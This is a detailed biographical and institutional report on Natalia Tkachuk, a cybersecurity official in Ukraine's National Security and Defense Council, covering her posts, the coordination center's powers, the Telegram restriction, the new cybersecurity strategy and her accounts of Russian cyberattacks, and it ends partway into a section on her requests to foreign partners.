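# Natalia Tkachuk: career and public role in Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council

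## Her posts, education and earlier career

Natalia Tkachuk is a Ukrainian official who runs information security and cybersecurity in the staff of the National Security and Defense Council (NSDC), the body under Ukraine's president that coordinates national security and defence policy. She is also secretary of the National Cybersecurity Coordination Center (NCCC), the Council's working body for coordinating and overseeing cybersecurity. She held the staff post by March 2021 and both posts by June 2022, a few months after Russia began its full-scale invasion. Since then she has described Russia's cyberattacks to reporters and at international meetings, including a European Parliament hearing in January 2026.

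Almost all public information about Tkachuk covers those years. Little is available about her earlier career beyond one short CV, which lists no employer.

### The Council, its staff and the coordination center

The president chairs the NSDC, whose members are ministers and security chiefs. The Secretary of the NSDC, whom the president appoints, runs its daily work with a permanent civil service staff, which English texts also call the Apparatus, the Office or the Secretariat. When President Volodymyr Zelenskyy restructured the staff in November 2025, he raised its maximum size from 237 to 252 full-time employees, as Interfax-Ukraine reported in *Zelenskyy raises max number of employees of the NSDC Apparatus* (2025). The Council has mattered much more than its small staff suggests. Bohdan Harasymiw, in the *Encyclopedia of Ukraine*, describes its "dominant role" during the war and leaves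 open whether that role will outlast the fighting.

In December 2015 hackers put malware into the control systems of the electricity grid in the Ivano-Frankivsk region and cut power to about 230,000 people for six hours. The Council then drew up a national cybersecurity strategy, and in June 2016 President Petro Poroshenko created the NCCC to help carry it out, as Krasnikov reported in *Poroshenko creates National Cybersecurity Center*. The center's first members included the chief of the general staff, the interior minister, the head of military intelligence and the head of the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU), the domestic security and counterintelligence agency.

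The NCCC is more a meeting of officials than an agency. Its members command the technicians, investigators and soldiers, and the Council's own employees supply the analysis and organisation. A presidential decree of January 2020 added 30 positions to the NSDC staff and gave the staff the job of supporting the center, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Oleksiy Danilov* (2020), a notice named after the Secretary at the time.

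Tkachuk heads a staff unit in the civil service that supports the NCCC, and she also has a named role in the center itself as its secretary. The secretary's exact duties are less clear. The Secretary of the NSDC heads the NCCC by virtue of his position, as UNN noted in *Zelenskyy appointed Umerov as head of the cybersecurity center* (2025). The 2020 notice assigns the deputy's role to whichever Deputy Secretary of the NSDC handles cybersecurity, but does not mention a secretary of the center. The title and the staff's supporting role suggest that the secretary keeps the work moving between meetings of much more senior officials, but this is only an inference.

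The two posts may not always have gone together. An NSDC notice of the first National Cybersecurity Summit in 2021 lists Tkachuk as head of the Information Security and Cybersecurity Service and Serhiy Prokopenko as head of a separate Service of the NCCC, so the staff then had one unit for her field and another for the center. The earliest notice that gives her both titles is from June 2022, when she spoke online to a conference in Helsingborg, Sweden (NSDC, *The Head of the specialized service of the NSDC Staff spoke about …*, 2022, heading truncated).

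Four titles need keeping apart, because two people hold them and two of them contain the word "secretary":

| Post | Holder | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of the NSDC | Ihor Klymenko, since August 2026 | Runs the Council's daily work |
| Head of the NCCC | Ihor Klymenko, since 14 September 2026 | Leads the coordination center |
| Secretary of the NCCC | Natalia Tkachuk, by June 2022 | A post inside the center |
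| Head of the information security and cyber unit | Natalia Tkachuk, by March 2021 | Runs one unit of the NSDC staff |

Journalists do mix them up. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua called her Secretary of the National Security and Defense Council when introducing an interview with her at the Kyiv Cyber Resilience Forum, in *All information from Telegram goes to the Russian special services* (2026). She has not held that office. The site gave her staff post correctly in the same sentence, so someone most likely wrote the Council's name in place of the center's.

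### Education and earlier career

Her CV is a single undated paragraph in English. According to it, she has a PhD in law in the field of national security and 20 years of practical experience in Ukraine's national security and defence sector, and she is responsible for coordination and control over the main state bodies that deal with information security and cybersecurity. The only other details are her two current titles. The CV does not include her university, dissertation title, degree year or any former employer.

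Her "PhD" could be either the newer doctorate or the older Candidate of Sciences degree, which Ukrainians routinely translate into English as "PhD". The twenty years of work are even harder to place, because the CV is undated. If someone wrote it between 2022, when her two titles first appear together, and 2026, she started work somewhere between 2002 and 2006. Twenty is also a round number, so I would not rely on either end of that range.

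The word "control" could also mislead. The NSDC uses the same pair, "coordination and control", to describe the task of the whole center in *Rustem Umerov Appointed Head of the National Cyber Security Coordination Center* (2025). The Ukrainian word, *kontrol*, usually means checking that others have done what they were supposed to do, which is much weaker than command. An outside source, The Record, described her role more modestly in the first months of the war. The editor's introduction to its 2022 interview, *From the front lines of 'the first real cyberwar'*, says she helps "coordinate and manage" the government's response to cyberthreats.

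Where she worked before the NSDC is unknown. She is a lawyer who specialised in national security and later moved into cybersecurity. That background would fit the SBU, which has its own cybersecurity department, but it would also fit the police, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the state's academies. There is no public evidence that any one of these is more likely than the others.

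There is too little evidence to credit Tkachuk with *Legal regulation of interaction between Security Service of Ukraine* (2018), an article in the journal *Information and law* about how the SBU and private companies work together on cybersecurity. The library portal of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences lists it under N. A. Tkachuk. The first initial and the subject fit, but the catalogue entry gives no full first name or affiliation, and Tkachuk is a common surname in Ukraine. The official notices about her don't give her patronymic, so the second initial can't be checked against them. Even if she did write the article, that would not show that she had worked for the SBU.

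### When she took the post, and what it is called

No decree or notice of her appointment has been found. The earliest dated record of her in the job is of a video meeting on 25 March 2021, described in the NSDC's *The second meeting of the National Cybersecurity Cluster took place* (2021). As head of the Information Security and Cybersecurity Service, she told 58 participants that the draft of a new national cybersecurity strategy had gone out for public discussion. She also thanked the people who had helped to develop the draft, which suggests that she had not just started, but how long she had been in the job is unknown.

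The unit dates back to at least October 2019, when Zelenskyy signed a decree that listed an Information Security and Cybersecurity Service among the 22 services of the NSDC staff (UNIAN, 2019). He issued another decree on the staff on 26 February 2021, a month before that video meeting, but there is no evidence that Tkachuk was appointed then.

From 2021 to the autumn of 2025, her unit was called a "Service". Her title still included that word on 9 October 2025, when the Azerbaijani news agency Report covered her conference speech in *IT army of 300,000 people defended Ukraine against Russian cyberattacks* (2025). On 3 November, Zelenskyy signed the decree that raised the staff ceiling and turned most of the services into departments. prm.ua's *Zelensky signed a decree on changing the structure* (2025) lists a Department of Information Security and Cyber Defense among the main divisions.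 By early February 2026, the Council was calling her the head of that department in *Ukraine Shares Cyber Defense Experience in War at European Parliament Hearings* (2026).

Her title therefore changed as part of a reorganisation of the whole staff, and the change does not indicate a promotion or a new job. Her work may have changed somewhat, since Interfax-Ukraine noted that some of the new departments had merged or taken on wider functions, but it did not specify which. dev.ua still used "Service" in its 2026 interview. Reporters outside Ukraine tend to avoid the distinction, and The Record in 2026 called her head of cyber and information security at the Council.

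The unit's English name varies even within the Council's own notices, and her CV uses a third word, "Directorate", for what is evidently the same unit.

The spelling of her first name also varies. The Council wrote "Nataliia" on 31 October in *Strengthening the transatlantic partnership* (2024), "Natalia" six days later in *Natalia Tkachuk* (2024), and "Nataliya" the following February in *Munich Cyber Security Conference*. All three render the Ukrainian Наталія. Nataliia follows Ukraine's official romanisation, Nataliya follows an older habit of writing the last letter as "ya", and Natalia is the familiar international form. The job titles match, so the spellings do not point to different people, but anyone searching for her needs all three.

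### The change above her

Dated notices or news reports show Tkachuk in post under three Secretaries of the NSDC. Oleksiy Danilov held the office when she first appears in the record. Oleksandr Lytvynenko replaced him in March 2024, and Rustem Umerov was Secretary by July 2025, when Zelenskyy also made him head of the NCCC.

Ihor Klymenko became Secretary in August 2026. He had led the National Police, including the country's cyber police, from 2019 and became interior minister in 2023. Antoniuk (2026) noted in *Zelensky appoints former police chief to lead Ukraine's cyber coordination center* that he does not appear to have a technical background in cybersecurity, and described his appointment as part of a wider reshuffle that had also brought in an acting defence minister and an acting head of the SBU. On 14 September, Zelenskyy signed the decree making Klymenko head of the NCCC, which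 the Council announced the next day in *Секретар РНБО Ігор Клименко очолив Національний координаційний центр кібербезпеки* ("NSDC Secretary Ihor Klymenko has become head of the National Cybersecurity Coordination Center"). The center's leadership goes with the Secretary's office, but the president still fills it by a separate decree, which in this case came some weeks after Klymenko became Secretary.

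The Council's page *Staff of the NSDC of Ukraine* lists the leadership under Klymenko and does not include Tkachuk. Her absence is not evidence that she has left, because the page names only the Secretary, his first deputy, another deputy and the head of the staff, and no heads of department.

Her latest dated official appearance in the job was at a meeting on 20 August 2026, where she presented the results of an interagency working group on information resilience to members of parliament. The Council published its account, *Україна має діяти проактивно* ("Ukraine must act proactively"), the next day and gave her title as head of the department. Klymenko took over the center a little over three weeks later. No later notice has turned up showing whether she stayed on under him.

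## What her office does

Tkachuk's office drafts strategy, coordinates the agencies that handle cybersecurity, and checks whether they have done what they agreed to. Other agencies, which she does not command, defend networks, arrest hackers and attack Russian systems.

### Legal powers

The NCCC's powers come from the Law on the Basic Principles of Ensuring Cybersecurity of October 2017. Under Article 5, the president coordinates cybersecurity through the NSDC. The center coordinates and oversees the security and defence bodies that work on cybersecurity, and proposes to the president what the national cybersecurity strategy should contain. The Cabinet of Ministers makes government cybersecurity policy and must supply the people, equipment and money. So the center can press a ministry to act, but it may need the government to turn its decisions into orders. Before parliament amended the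 law in 2025, Article 5 did not mention the center's secretary, so it gave Tkachuk no powers of her own.

The agencies in the table below do most of the practical work. The NCCC set out their duties in the NSDC's *Огляд національної системи кібербезпеки України 2025* ("Review of Ukraine's National Cybersecurity System 2025").

| Body | Main work in cybersecurity |
|---|---|
| State Service of Special Communications (SSSCIP) | Protects state information systems, sets technical standards and runs the response team CERT-UA |
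| Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) | Counters cyber espionage, terrorism and sabotage, and secretly tests whether critical infrastructure is ready for an attack |
| National Police, including the cyber police | Prevents and investigates cybercrime |
| Defence Ministry and General Staff | Prepare to repel military attacks in cyberspace and protect military networks |
| Intelligence agencies | Collect information on foreign threats |
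| National Bank | Regulates cybersecurity in the financial sector and runs its response team |
| Foreign Ministry | Handles cyber diplomacy and sanctions |

The SBU, for example, has its own Cybersecurity Situation Centre and further centres in its regional offices (SBU, *Cyber Security Situation Centre*). The NCCC adds a joint response group in which the agencies regularly exchange information about threats. Private companies are also part of the system because they own much of the critical infrastructure and in some cases must report incidents to CERT-UA.

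### The 2025 changes

Parliament passed the amending law, No. 4336-IX, on 27 March 2025, and Zelenskyy signed it on 17 April. The head of the SSSCIP, Oleksandr Potii, welcomed the law for dividing roles more clearly (*Inside Ukraine's New Digital Defense Strategy to Counter Russian Cyber Onslaught*). According to the NCCC's review, it also greatly expanded his own agency's role. The SSSCIP had mainly written rules, but it now also runs the national response to incidents and can issue binding demands to the owners of information systems.

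The SBU became the coordinator for work against cyber espionage, terrorism and sabotage. The Foreign Ministry joined the list of main cybersecurity bodies and coordinates cyber diplomacy, while the SSSCIP coordinates sectoral and regional response teams. The NCCC received general coordination of the incident response system, a standing joint group for crises, and coordination of the state's public communications about cybersecurity. At least four bodies therefore now have some coordinating role, and the NCCC has the broadest mandate of these.

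The 2025 changes gave the center a formal role in planning attacks on an enemy's systems and introduced the term "strategic cyber operations" into Ukrainian law. The NCCC sets priorities for these operations, proposes them to the president and coordinates the agencies that take part. A 2022 amendment had already defined "active counteraction" to cover neutralising the aggressor state's systems and networks. There is no public evidence that Tkachuk has played a part in any particular operation.

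The review is less clear about whether the center can declare a cyber crisis. In one passage it can, and in another it only prepares proposals to declare one. The second is more likely, since the center mostly makes proposals on other equally important matters.

The NCCC's verdict on the whole arrangement is favourable. It calls the system "fairly balanced" and describes itself as the coordinating core. This is a body marking its own work, although it also sent questions to nearly 100 state institutions in March 2026 and interviewed officials from the main agencies. I would give more weight to its criticisms, since it had less reason to make them:

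- Many organisations still concentrate on cleaning up after incidents and do too little to prevent them.
- Regional bodies have far weaker equipment and staffing than central ones, which gives attackers a way in.
- Officials who neglect security rarely face serious penalties.
- The agencies have no common procedure for a cyberattack that is also a terrorist act or a civil emergency.

The last of these is the most awkward for the NCCC, because its main purpose is to get agencies to act together. It also criticizes parliament for not voting in 2025 on a bill to create military Cyber Forces, a question open for more than four years. The center can do little about the delay beyond continuing to ask for a vote.

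### Cybersecurity Strategy 3.0

Tkachuk's clearest personal role is in the new national cybersecurity strategy. She opened a public discussion of the draft in Kyiv and then presented it. The Council published its account, *Стратегія кібербезпеки України 3.0*, on 12 June 2026, with an English version, *Ukraine's Cybersecurity Strategy 3.0*. In March 2021 she also reported on the draft of the strategy now in force, which the president approved five months later.

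She named eight priorities for the new draft: proactive cyber defence (her term for acting against an attacker's systems as well as protecting one's own), digital sovereignty, public-private partnerships, innovation, critical infrastructure, the security of military systems, future talent and international cooperation. The draft's seven formal objectives cover mostly the same topics and add incident response and cybercrime. "Digital sovereignty" means less dependence on foreign technology. The draft commits Ukraine to moving away from IT products made in countries with policies unfriendly to Ukraine, including countries that support Russia.

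The trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение reported in *У Києві обговорили «Стратегію кібербезпеки України 3.0»* (2026) that the draft would also replace yearly plans, which often failed, with long-term operational plans, and that the NCCC would check how well agencies carried them out. The draft also provides for "digital embassies", which hold copies of essential state data abroad so that the data would survive a missile strike on a Ukrainian data centre. Its approach to defence includes wearing down the attacker's resources.

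The draft presents AI mainly as a threat. Dmytro Sizov wrote in *Україна формує нову Стратегію кібербезпеки* (2026), on the technology site InternetUA, that the draft takes into account the use of AI for cyberattacks, information operations and automated searches for software vulnerabilities. He added that these uses call for new means of protection and response, but neither he nor the Council described any specific measure. The center's review of 2025 reports that attackers have already built large language models into malware so that it can generate code during an attack.

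Officials have often cited the old strategy's completion rate in its favour. Potii said in June that agencies had completed 86% of its planned measures by the end of 2025, and Tkachuk repeated the figure. The rate was 32% in 2022, but a low start was to be expected because the government's plan for carrying out the strategy dates only from February of that year, three weeks before the full-scale invasion.

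The 86% figure measures completed tasks, not how secure the country is. The review that reports it also finds that prevention is weak and that the Cyber Forces do not exist. The NCCC monitors progress with its own online tool, described in the NSDC's *CyberTracker* (2026), and in January 2026 it trained staff from ministries and regional administrations to use it. If those bodies enter their own results, as the training suggests, they are partly assessing their own work. A US State Department project supported the tool's development and helped pay for the June event, but there is no known outside audit of the figure.

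On 27 October Tkachuk chaired the final meeting of the interagency group preparing the draft strategy, with representatives of a dozen bodies from the SBU to the National Bank. According to the NSDC's notice of the next day, they agreed on which proposed changes to accept and decided to send the text to the NCCC and then to the full Council. Potii said at the meeting that both attackers and defenders already use AI and that the strategy should help the state detect new threats in time.

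The notice of that meeting also shows that Tkachuk stayed on under Klymenko. It lists both of her titles, and the meeting took place on the Secretary's instructions six weeks after he became head of the center.

The NSDC reported on 30 October that the NCCC had met, but it is unclear whether the NCCC endorsed the draft strategy at that meeting. No known presidential decree has adopted the strategy. The president approved the previous strategy by decree, so the new one probably needs a decree too.

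### The information resilience group

Her department also deals with information security, which in Ukrainian official usage includes disinformation. Before the 2025 changes, the 2017 law excluded the content of messages and, with narrow exceptions, social networks. Work against Russian propaganda therefore needs a different arrangement. Since at least August 2026, the Council has had an interagency working group for this, which deals with the state's information resilience under martial law.

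The group brings together the security and defence services, central government bodies, research institutes and some non-state participants. It meets every week, and its members stay in touch and exchange analysis between meetings. According to the NSDC, the group's main task is to counter Russian disinformation and psychological operations. It also tries to ensure that the state speaks promptly on subjects that matter to the public and that agencies give consistent messages at home and abroad.

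Tkachuk presented the group's results on 20 August to a parliamentary commission that investigates Russian crimes against journalists. She argued that the group had proved that constant working-level coordination was valuable, and that the next step was to give it an institutional form and create a mechanism for strategic coordination. The group already works permanently, so she seems to want formal standing and a say in longer-term planning. She did not explain what legal form this should take or who would run it.

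The group's effectiveness is hard to judge. Members of parliament praised its coordination, but the Council did not publish examples of operations the group had disrupted or any measure of its effect. Tkachuk's role is also only partly clear. She presented the results and argued for the next step, while Andriy Kovalenko, head of the Center for Countering Disinformation, gave the briefing on Russian narratives and the networks that spread them. The account does not identify the group's chair.

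### The Telegram recommendation

On 19 September 2024 the NCCC decided to restrict Telegram, one of the most popular messaging apps in Ukraine. The NSDC's *The NCCC has decided to restrict the use of Telegram* (2024) describes a ban on installing or using the app on the official devices of government officials, soldiers, security and defence employees, and staff of companies that run critical infrastructure. People who need Telegram for official duties are exempt.

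International coverage treated this as an order. The Associated Press reported a ban in ABC News' *Ukraine bans Telegram app on state-issued devices because of Russian security threat*. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine plans to restrict Telegram use for government, military, critical infrastructure* more carefully reported that the center had "recommended restrictions". The day after the meeting, Lytvynenko, then Secretary of the NSDC, confirmed that the decision was a recommendation to the government and said it did not affect state bodies' official Telegram channels, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Restriction on use of Telegram doesn't refer to state authorities' channels* (2024). Officials' personal phones were also exempt. The same day, Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian officials and the military have been banned from using Telegram* (2024) reported that government agencies were in no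 hurry to comply.

The Council's text does not mention Tkachuk, so her part in the decision is unknown. She has since defended the decision in public, saying in her 2026 interview with dev.ua that the NCCC had been the first body to recommend such a ban and that "all information that passes through this messenger ends up with Russian special services". She also said that Telegram spreads malware to government computers. She refuses to use Telegram and asks people to send her documents through WhatsApp or other secure messengers.

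She gave no evidence in the interview for her claim about Russian access. The nearest thing to support is what Kyrylo Budanov, then head of military intelligence, told the 2024 meeting. The Council wrote that he had provided "substantiated evidence" that Russian services could read users' personal messages, including deleted ones, and obtain their personal data, but it did not publish that evidence. His claim is also narrower than hers, since being able to read messages is different from receiving everything that passes through the app.

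Telegram denied the accusation in 2024, saying that it had never given messaging data to any country, including Russia, and that nobody can recover deleted messages. Outsiders cannot fully check these claims either. Ordinary Telegram chats, unlike the optional "secret chats", are not end-to-end encrypted, so the company could technically read them.

In July 2026 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, charged Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in absentia with aiding terrorism, as Коммерсантъ reported in *Какие претензии предъявляли к Telegram в России и за рубежом* (2026). Russia alleges that Ukrainian intelligence used Telegram to organise attacks on Russian territory, which Durov denies, according to InternetUA's *Йорданія заблокує Telegram через загрози національній безпеці* (2026). The FSB would have less reason to prosecute Durov if it already received everything on Telegram. This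 does not disprove her claim, because the FSB could have access to the data and still want control of the company, but on the public evidence "all information" is an overstatement.

There is a good case for keeping Telegram off official devices even without that claim. At the 2024 meeting, the SBU and the General Staff described phishing, malware, attempts to locate users and the use of Telegram to adjust missile strikes, and these risks are hard to justify on an official phone. In November 2026, InternetUA still listed Ukraine among the countries that restrict Telegram only on official devices. In June of that year, the police official Andriy Nebytov argued that even a full block would not end the recruitment of Ukrainians by hostile intelligence services, as РБК-Україна reported in *Блокування Telegram в Україні*.

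### The energy exercise

The office's more ordinary work included a table-top exercise for about 25 specialists from the fuel and energy industry. In such exercises, participants talk through an imagined attack and decide who would do what. The aim was to develop a procedure for responding to cyber threats and hybrid threats, which combine several methods of attack. The NSDC's *Nataliia Tkachuk*, an undated notice probably from before late September 2024, does not describe the scenario or the weaknesses participants found.

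Tkachuk opened the event. She said the NCCC had introduced such exercises in Ukraine and that the cybersecurity strategy requires them. She argued that the need for them was growing because Russia had begun timing cyberattacks to coincide with missile strikes on critical infrastructure.

The International Cyber Academy and the European Cyber Security Initiative ran this project in coordination with the Energy Ministry. The US Embassy and the Estonian Foreign Ministry funded it. The NCCC promoted the method and got it into the strategy, and Tkachuk's documented part was the opening speech.

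Persuasion is a large part of the job, judging by her 2026 interview with dev.ua. She complained that some members of parliament were publishing details about the energy system that Russia then used to adjust its cyberattacks. She also said that a second strike in Kharkiv came immediately after local authorities announced they had restored a damaged facility, but gave no date or further details. She asked politicians and officials to keep quiet about what Russia had destroyed and what Ukraine had repaired.

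## Her account of Russia's cyberattacks, 2022 to 2026

In the first of her two fullest interviews, in spring 2022, Tkachuk said that most Russian cyberattacks aimed to destroy data. In the second, in February 2026, she said that Russia mainly wanted to stay hidden in Ukrainian systems and collect intelligence. Other agencies and outside researchers have described much the same change, although Russia has never given up destructive attacks.

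The earlier interview is in The Record, a news site owned by the security company Recorded Future. It has no printed date but is most likely from April 2022, because she mentions the destruction in Bucha and one of the picture files is labelled with that month. A Recorded Future analyst questioned her in Ukrainian, and other analysts translated her answers. The later interview, with dev.ua, is much shorter. She made similar points in February 2026 in The Record's *Ukraine says cyberattacks on energy grid now used to guide missile strikes* (2026).

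Interviews like these are good evidence of how her office saw the war and what it wanted the public and foreign partners to understand, but much weaker evidence about any particular attack. Tkachuk works with the agencies that respond to attacks, but much of what they know is secret. When a member of parliament asked in April 2026 about the most serious incidents of the previous year, an SSSCIP official offered to name the victims only in private, according to the committee's transcript. Tkachuk also has reasons to stress the size of the threat and the success of the defence, since Ukraine asks its partners to pay for cyber defence projects. Her claims are therefore more credible where someone outside her office has reported the same thing.

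### "The first real cyberwar"

Tkachuk told The Record in 2022, "We are now witnessing the first real cyberwar." In her view, Russia had changed how it planned attacks, preparing them against a particular sector and launching them in waves while constant small incidents gave them cover. She did not claim that the number of attacks had risen. The main targets were government agencies, energy, telecommunications and banks. Most of the attacks used wipers, programs that erase data.

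She also said that unfriendly countries other than Russia and Belarus were using the war as cover to spy on Ukrainian government agencies. She did not name them, but promised to do so once investigators were sure. In 2026 she named North Korea as an attacker, though it is unclear whether it was one of the countries she meant in 2022.

Others also used the word "cyberwar". Yurii Shchyhol, then head of the SSSCIP, called the conflict the world's first cyberwar in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's cyber chief says Kyiv is winning world's first cyberwar*. Tom Burt of Microsoft spoke of "full-scale cyberwar", but The Washington Post contrasted this with the view of Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher, who saw "a lot of cyber fizzle, but not a lot of cyber bang". The Markup's *The Cyberwar That Never Arrived* (2022), published in the same month as Tkachuk's interview, was also sceptical.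 The Carnegie Endowment later concluded that Russia's destructive cyberattacks may have modestly helped the initial invasion but had done negligible damage since.

Part of this dispute is about whether "cyberwar" refers to effort or to results. Tkachuk said that defenders found and blocked most attacks early, so she and the sceptics could both be right. Her account is harder to reconcile with the Carnegie Endowment's finding that destructive attacks fell sharply within the first several weeks of the war, since in April she still described data destruction as the main purpose. She may have meant the whole period since the invasion.

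### From destruction to intelligence gathering

By 2026 she was dividing the war into two phases. At first, she told dev.ua, Russia expected a quick victory, made no attempt to hide and tried to destroy systems completely and cause large blackouts. When it realised that the war would be long, she said, it turned to gathering intelligence, above all from military systems, and it uses that intelligence to adjust its strikes. This explanation makes sense, because secret access to a network is much more useful to an army that expects to fight for years than to one that expects to win in days.

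She gave The Record a second reason: "Russia sees that missiles are a much easier way to destroy infrastructure". Hackers help to aim the missiles and to check the damage afterwards.

Destructive attacks may also have become harder to carry out, a third possible reason that she did not give in either 2026 interview. CERT-UA recorded 1,048 incidents of critical or high severity in 2022, 367 in 2023 and 59 in 2024, according to a chart in Orange Cyberdefense's *Offense is the best defense*. In 2025 there were 12. A change in Russia's aims or better defences could explain the fall, and the figures don't distinguish between them. It is also unclear whether CERT-UA graded incidents the same way throughout.

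The best outside support for her account concerns Sandworm, a Russian military intelligence hacking group that has long specialised in sabotage. The Record reported that Google's analysts have also seen the group move from destructive attacks towards intelligence gathering. Potii told The Record that attackers were mapping energy facilities, following repair crews and measuring how fast the system recovered.

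CERT-UA's report on the second half of 2025 describes a move from quick theft, in which malware steals files and leaves nothing behind, to lasting access. This supports Tkachuk's account less than it might seem to, because both are usually forms of spying. The change is in how Russia spies, not a move away from destruction. The NCCC's review of 2025 describes the same shift as Tkachuk, almost in her words, but it is not independent confirmation because it comes from her own center.

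The review also lists attacks that do not fit a neat division into two phases:

- In December 2023 an attack on the mobile operator Kyivstar cut off about 24 million subscribers.
- In December 2024 hackers tried to destroy the data in the Justice Ministry's state registers.
- In February 2025, during a sharp cold spell, they disabled equipment at several heating companies.
- In March 2025 they wiped servers and backups at the state railway, which stopped online ticket sales but not the trains.

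The Kyivstar attack came almost two years into the war, long after Russia had lost hope of a quick victory. The NCCC's explanation is that large destructive attacks have become rare and now serve mainly to frighten the public. That is plausible for the railway attack, but the heating attacks could have done direct harm in freezing weather.

Her emphasis on military systems is hard to check against public figures. Only 9% of the incidents CERT-UA recorded in the first half of 2026 hit the security and defence sector, compared with 37% for local authorities, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *У першому півріччі CERT-UA зафіксувала 3137 кіберінцидентів* (2026). But the armed forces' cybersecurity units handle many attacks on the military, and CERT-UA warns that its figures understate the number of these attacks.

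Tkachuk has not said when the change happened. She had already listed spying among Russian hackers' tasks in 2022, so the change seems to be one of emphasis.

### Repair details and drone makers

Tkachuk has asked officials to keep quiet about damage and repairs because announcements can tell hackers what a missile destroyed, which is information they seek inside energy companies' networks. She told The Record that the attackers want to know which equipment is gone, how quickly repairs are moving and where the replacement parts come from. She told dev.ua that such announcements are "cheap PR" and that people will see for themselves whether the lights are on. She also criticized some politicians and Telegram channels for blaming a cyberattack when equipment failed in a severe frost, before anyone had checked.

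Silence would deny Russia only one of its sources of information. The NCCC's review describes Russian hackers breaking into surveillance cameras to aim strikes and assess the results. An SBU official told the parliamentary committee that in 2025 the agency had dealt with more than 30,000 internet-exposed cameras with weak or default passwords or known flaws.

She also warned that the private companies and start-ups that build drones often cannot afford good security. An enemy, she said, could use a flaw in a drone's firmware, its built-in software, to take control of it, or could enter military networks through the developer's systems. She said that the NCCC was coordinating work to protect the industry and that the state offered developers free services.

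There is good evidence that Russia is attacking these companies. In October 2025 hackers broke into the website of a developer whose program many people use to load firmware onto small attack drones. They replaced the program with an infected copy that gave them remote access to users' computers, according to the NCCC's review. An SBU official told the committee that the agency had found that the enemy had entered the systems of some firms working on state defence orders. These cases support her concern about suppliers, but they do not show that anyone has seized a drone through its firmware.

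The same weakness exists beyond the drone industry. Volunteers who donate computers to the security forces sometimes save money by installing unlicensed software, and Sandworm spreads infected copies of Windows and Microsoft Office to exploit this. According to the review, this tactic has worked repeatedly.

### Two forecasts from 2022

Two of the predictions Tkachuk made in the 2022 interview are specific enough to test. She expected Russian intelligence to use criminal hackers more, especially against Western countries. She also expected such attacks to turn to industrial espionage, because sanctions had cut Russia off from technology it could not replace.

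The first prediction has mostly come true. The NCCC's review describes Russian intelligence services protecting criminal groups and giving them advanced tools in return for larger attacks and access to intelligence. It also describes Void Blizzard, a Russian espionage group, buying stolen login data on criminal forums, and cites Microsoft and the Dutch intelligence services on the group. Buying from criminals is a looser relationship than directing them, but it is still a way of using them.

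The evidence is thinner for the part of the forecast about the West. The review's clearest examples there are groups that pose as patriotic volunteers, such as Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, which a US government advisory links to Russian military intelligence. These groups mostly attack Western countries, but they are a cover for the state, not ordinary criminals. The forecast was also fairly safe, because Tkachuk already believed in 2022 that no hacker could operate for long in Russia without cooperating with the intelligence services. The review does not measure how much that cooperation has grown since.

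Her second forecast was right about the spying, but the link to sanctions is unproven. According to the review, Gamaredon, a group in Russia's FSB, and the North Korean group Lazarus used shared infrastructure in 2025 to attack European defence companies and Ukrainian drone makers and steal their technology. The review attributes the growing attacks on drone makers to the war, because Russia needs a way through the belt of drones along the front line. It mentions sanctions as one cause of weaknesses in Russia's own cyber defences. Sanctions may well have increased Russia's demand for stolen technology, but Russia would want Ukraine's drone designs for the war anyway.

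She had also presented the two forecasts as one development, with criminal groups doing the industrial spying, but in the best documented case two state groups did it.

### Counting the attacks

The NSDC's notice of her January 2026 briefing to the European Parliament reports "nearly 6,000 cyberattacks" in 2025, 37% more than in 2024. It gives no source, but the number almost certainly comes from CERT-UA. The team handled 5,927 incidents in 2025, up 37.4% from 4,315 in 2024, according to dev.ua's *In 2025, the number of hostile cyberattacks increased by 37%* (2026).

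Most of these incidents were less serious than the word "cyberattacks" suggests. UNN's *Hackers change tactics* reported 2,058 cases of malware distribution, 1,727 of phishing and 988 of infection, which together make up about four-fifths of the total. CERT-UA rated 5,839 of the 5,927 incidents as medium. An SSSCIP official told the parliamentary committee that the team had given practical help in some cases and had simply recorded and blocked the incident in others.

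The 37% increase also does not show that growth had stopped by the time she presented it. The half-yearly counts from the first half of 2024 to the first half of 2026 are 1,740, 2,575, 3,018, 2,909 and 3,137. (The first is the 2024 total minus the second-half figure that dev.ua reported.) Most of the rise therefore came between early 2024 and early 2025. The count fell by 4% in the second half of 2025, the first fall since the full-scale invasion, and rose by 8% in the first half of 2026.

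Other officials have given very different numbers:

| Who counted | Period | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-UA | 2025 | 5,927 | Incidents the team recorded or handled, including phishing and minor malware |
| CERT-UA | First half of 2026 | 3,137 | The same, over six months |
| SBU | 2025 | 3,010 | Attacks and "critical incidents" it says it stopped |
| SBU | February 2022 to July 2026 | Over 16,000 | The largest attacks, which the SBU handles |
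| Digital minister | A typical year | 2,000–3,000 | Attacks on state and private digital systems |
| National Police | 2025 | 26,900 | Registered cybercrimes, many of them online fraud |

Volodymyr Karastelov, head of the SBU's cybersecurity department, gave the agency's total in InternetUA's *СБУ нейтралізувала понад 16 тис. російських кібератак від початку великої війни* (2026). The total was over 14,000 in January, according to ArmyInform's *In 2025, SSU Cyber Specialists Repelled More Than 3,000 Enemy Cyberattacks* (2026). Karastelov said that it covers only the largest attacks, but this is hard to reconcile with CERT-UA's records. The SBU stopped 3,010 attacks and "critical incidents" in 2025, while CERT-UA recorded one critical incident and 11 of high severity. The two agencies must be using different definitions, counting different sets of victims, or both.

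Adding the SBU's and the SSSCIP's figures would not give a national total either, because the two agencies probably counted some of the same attacks. Both, for instance, worked on the attack on the Justice Ministry's registers.

The minister's estimate is the hardest to interpret. Oksana Ferchuk said in a radio interview that "we" record 2,000 to 3,000 attacks a year and do not separate state systems from private ones, according to InternetUA's *В Україні щороку фіксують близько 2-3 тисяч кібератак на цифрові системи* (2026). She did not explain who records the attacks or what counts as one. Her upper figure is close to the SBU's annual figure, perhaps by coincidence. It is about half the figure in the notice of Tkachuk's briefing, even though the NCCC is meant to coordinate the state's public communications about cyberattacks.

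## What she has asked of Ukraine's partners, and her statements on disinformation and AI

Since 2022, Tkachuk has presented her account of Russia's attacks to foreign audiences, and her requests to them have changed. At first she asked for weapons for Ukraine. By 2025 she was offering Ukrainian experience and urging Europe to build a shared defence that could also strike Russian systems.

Her own office wrote most of the reports of these speeches. The reports typically give a summary and one or two quotations, and leave out the questions she was asked and any disagreement.

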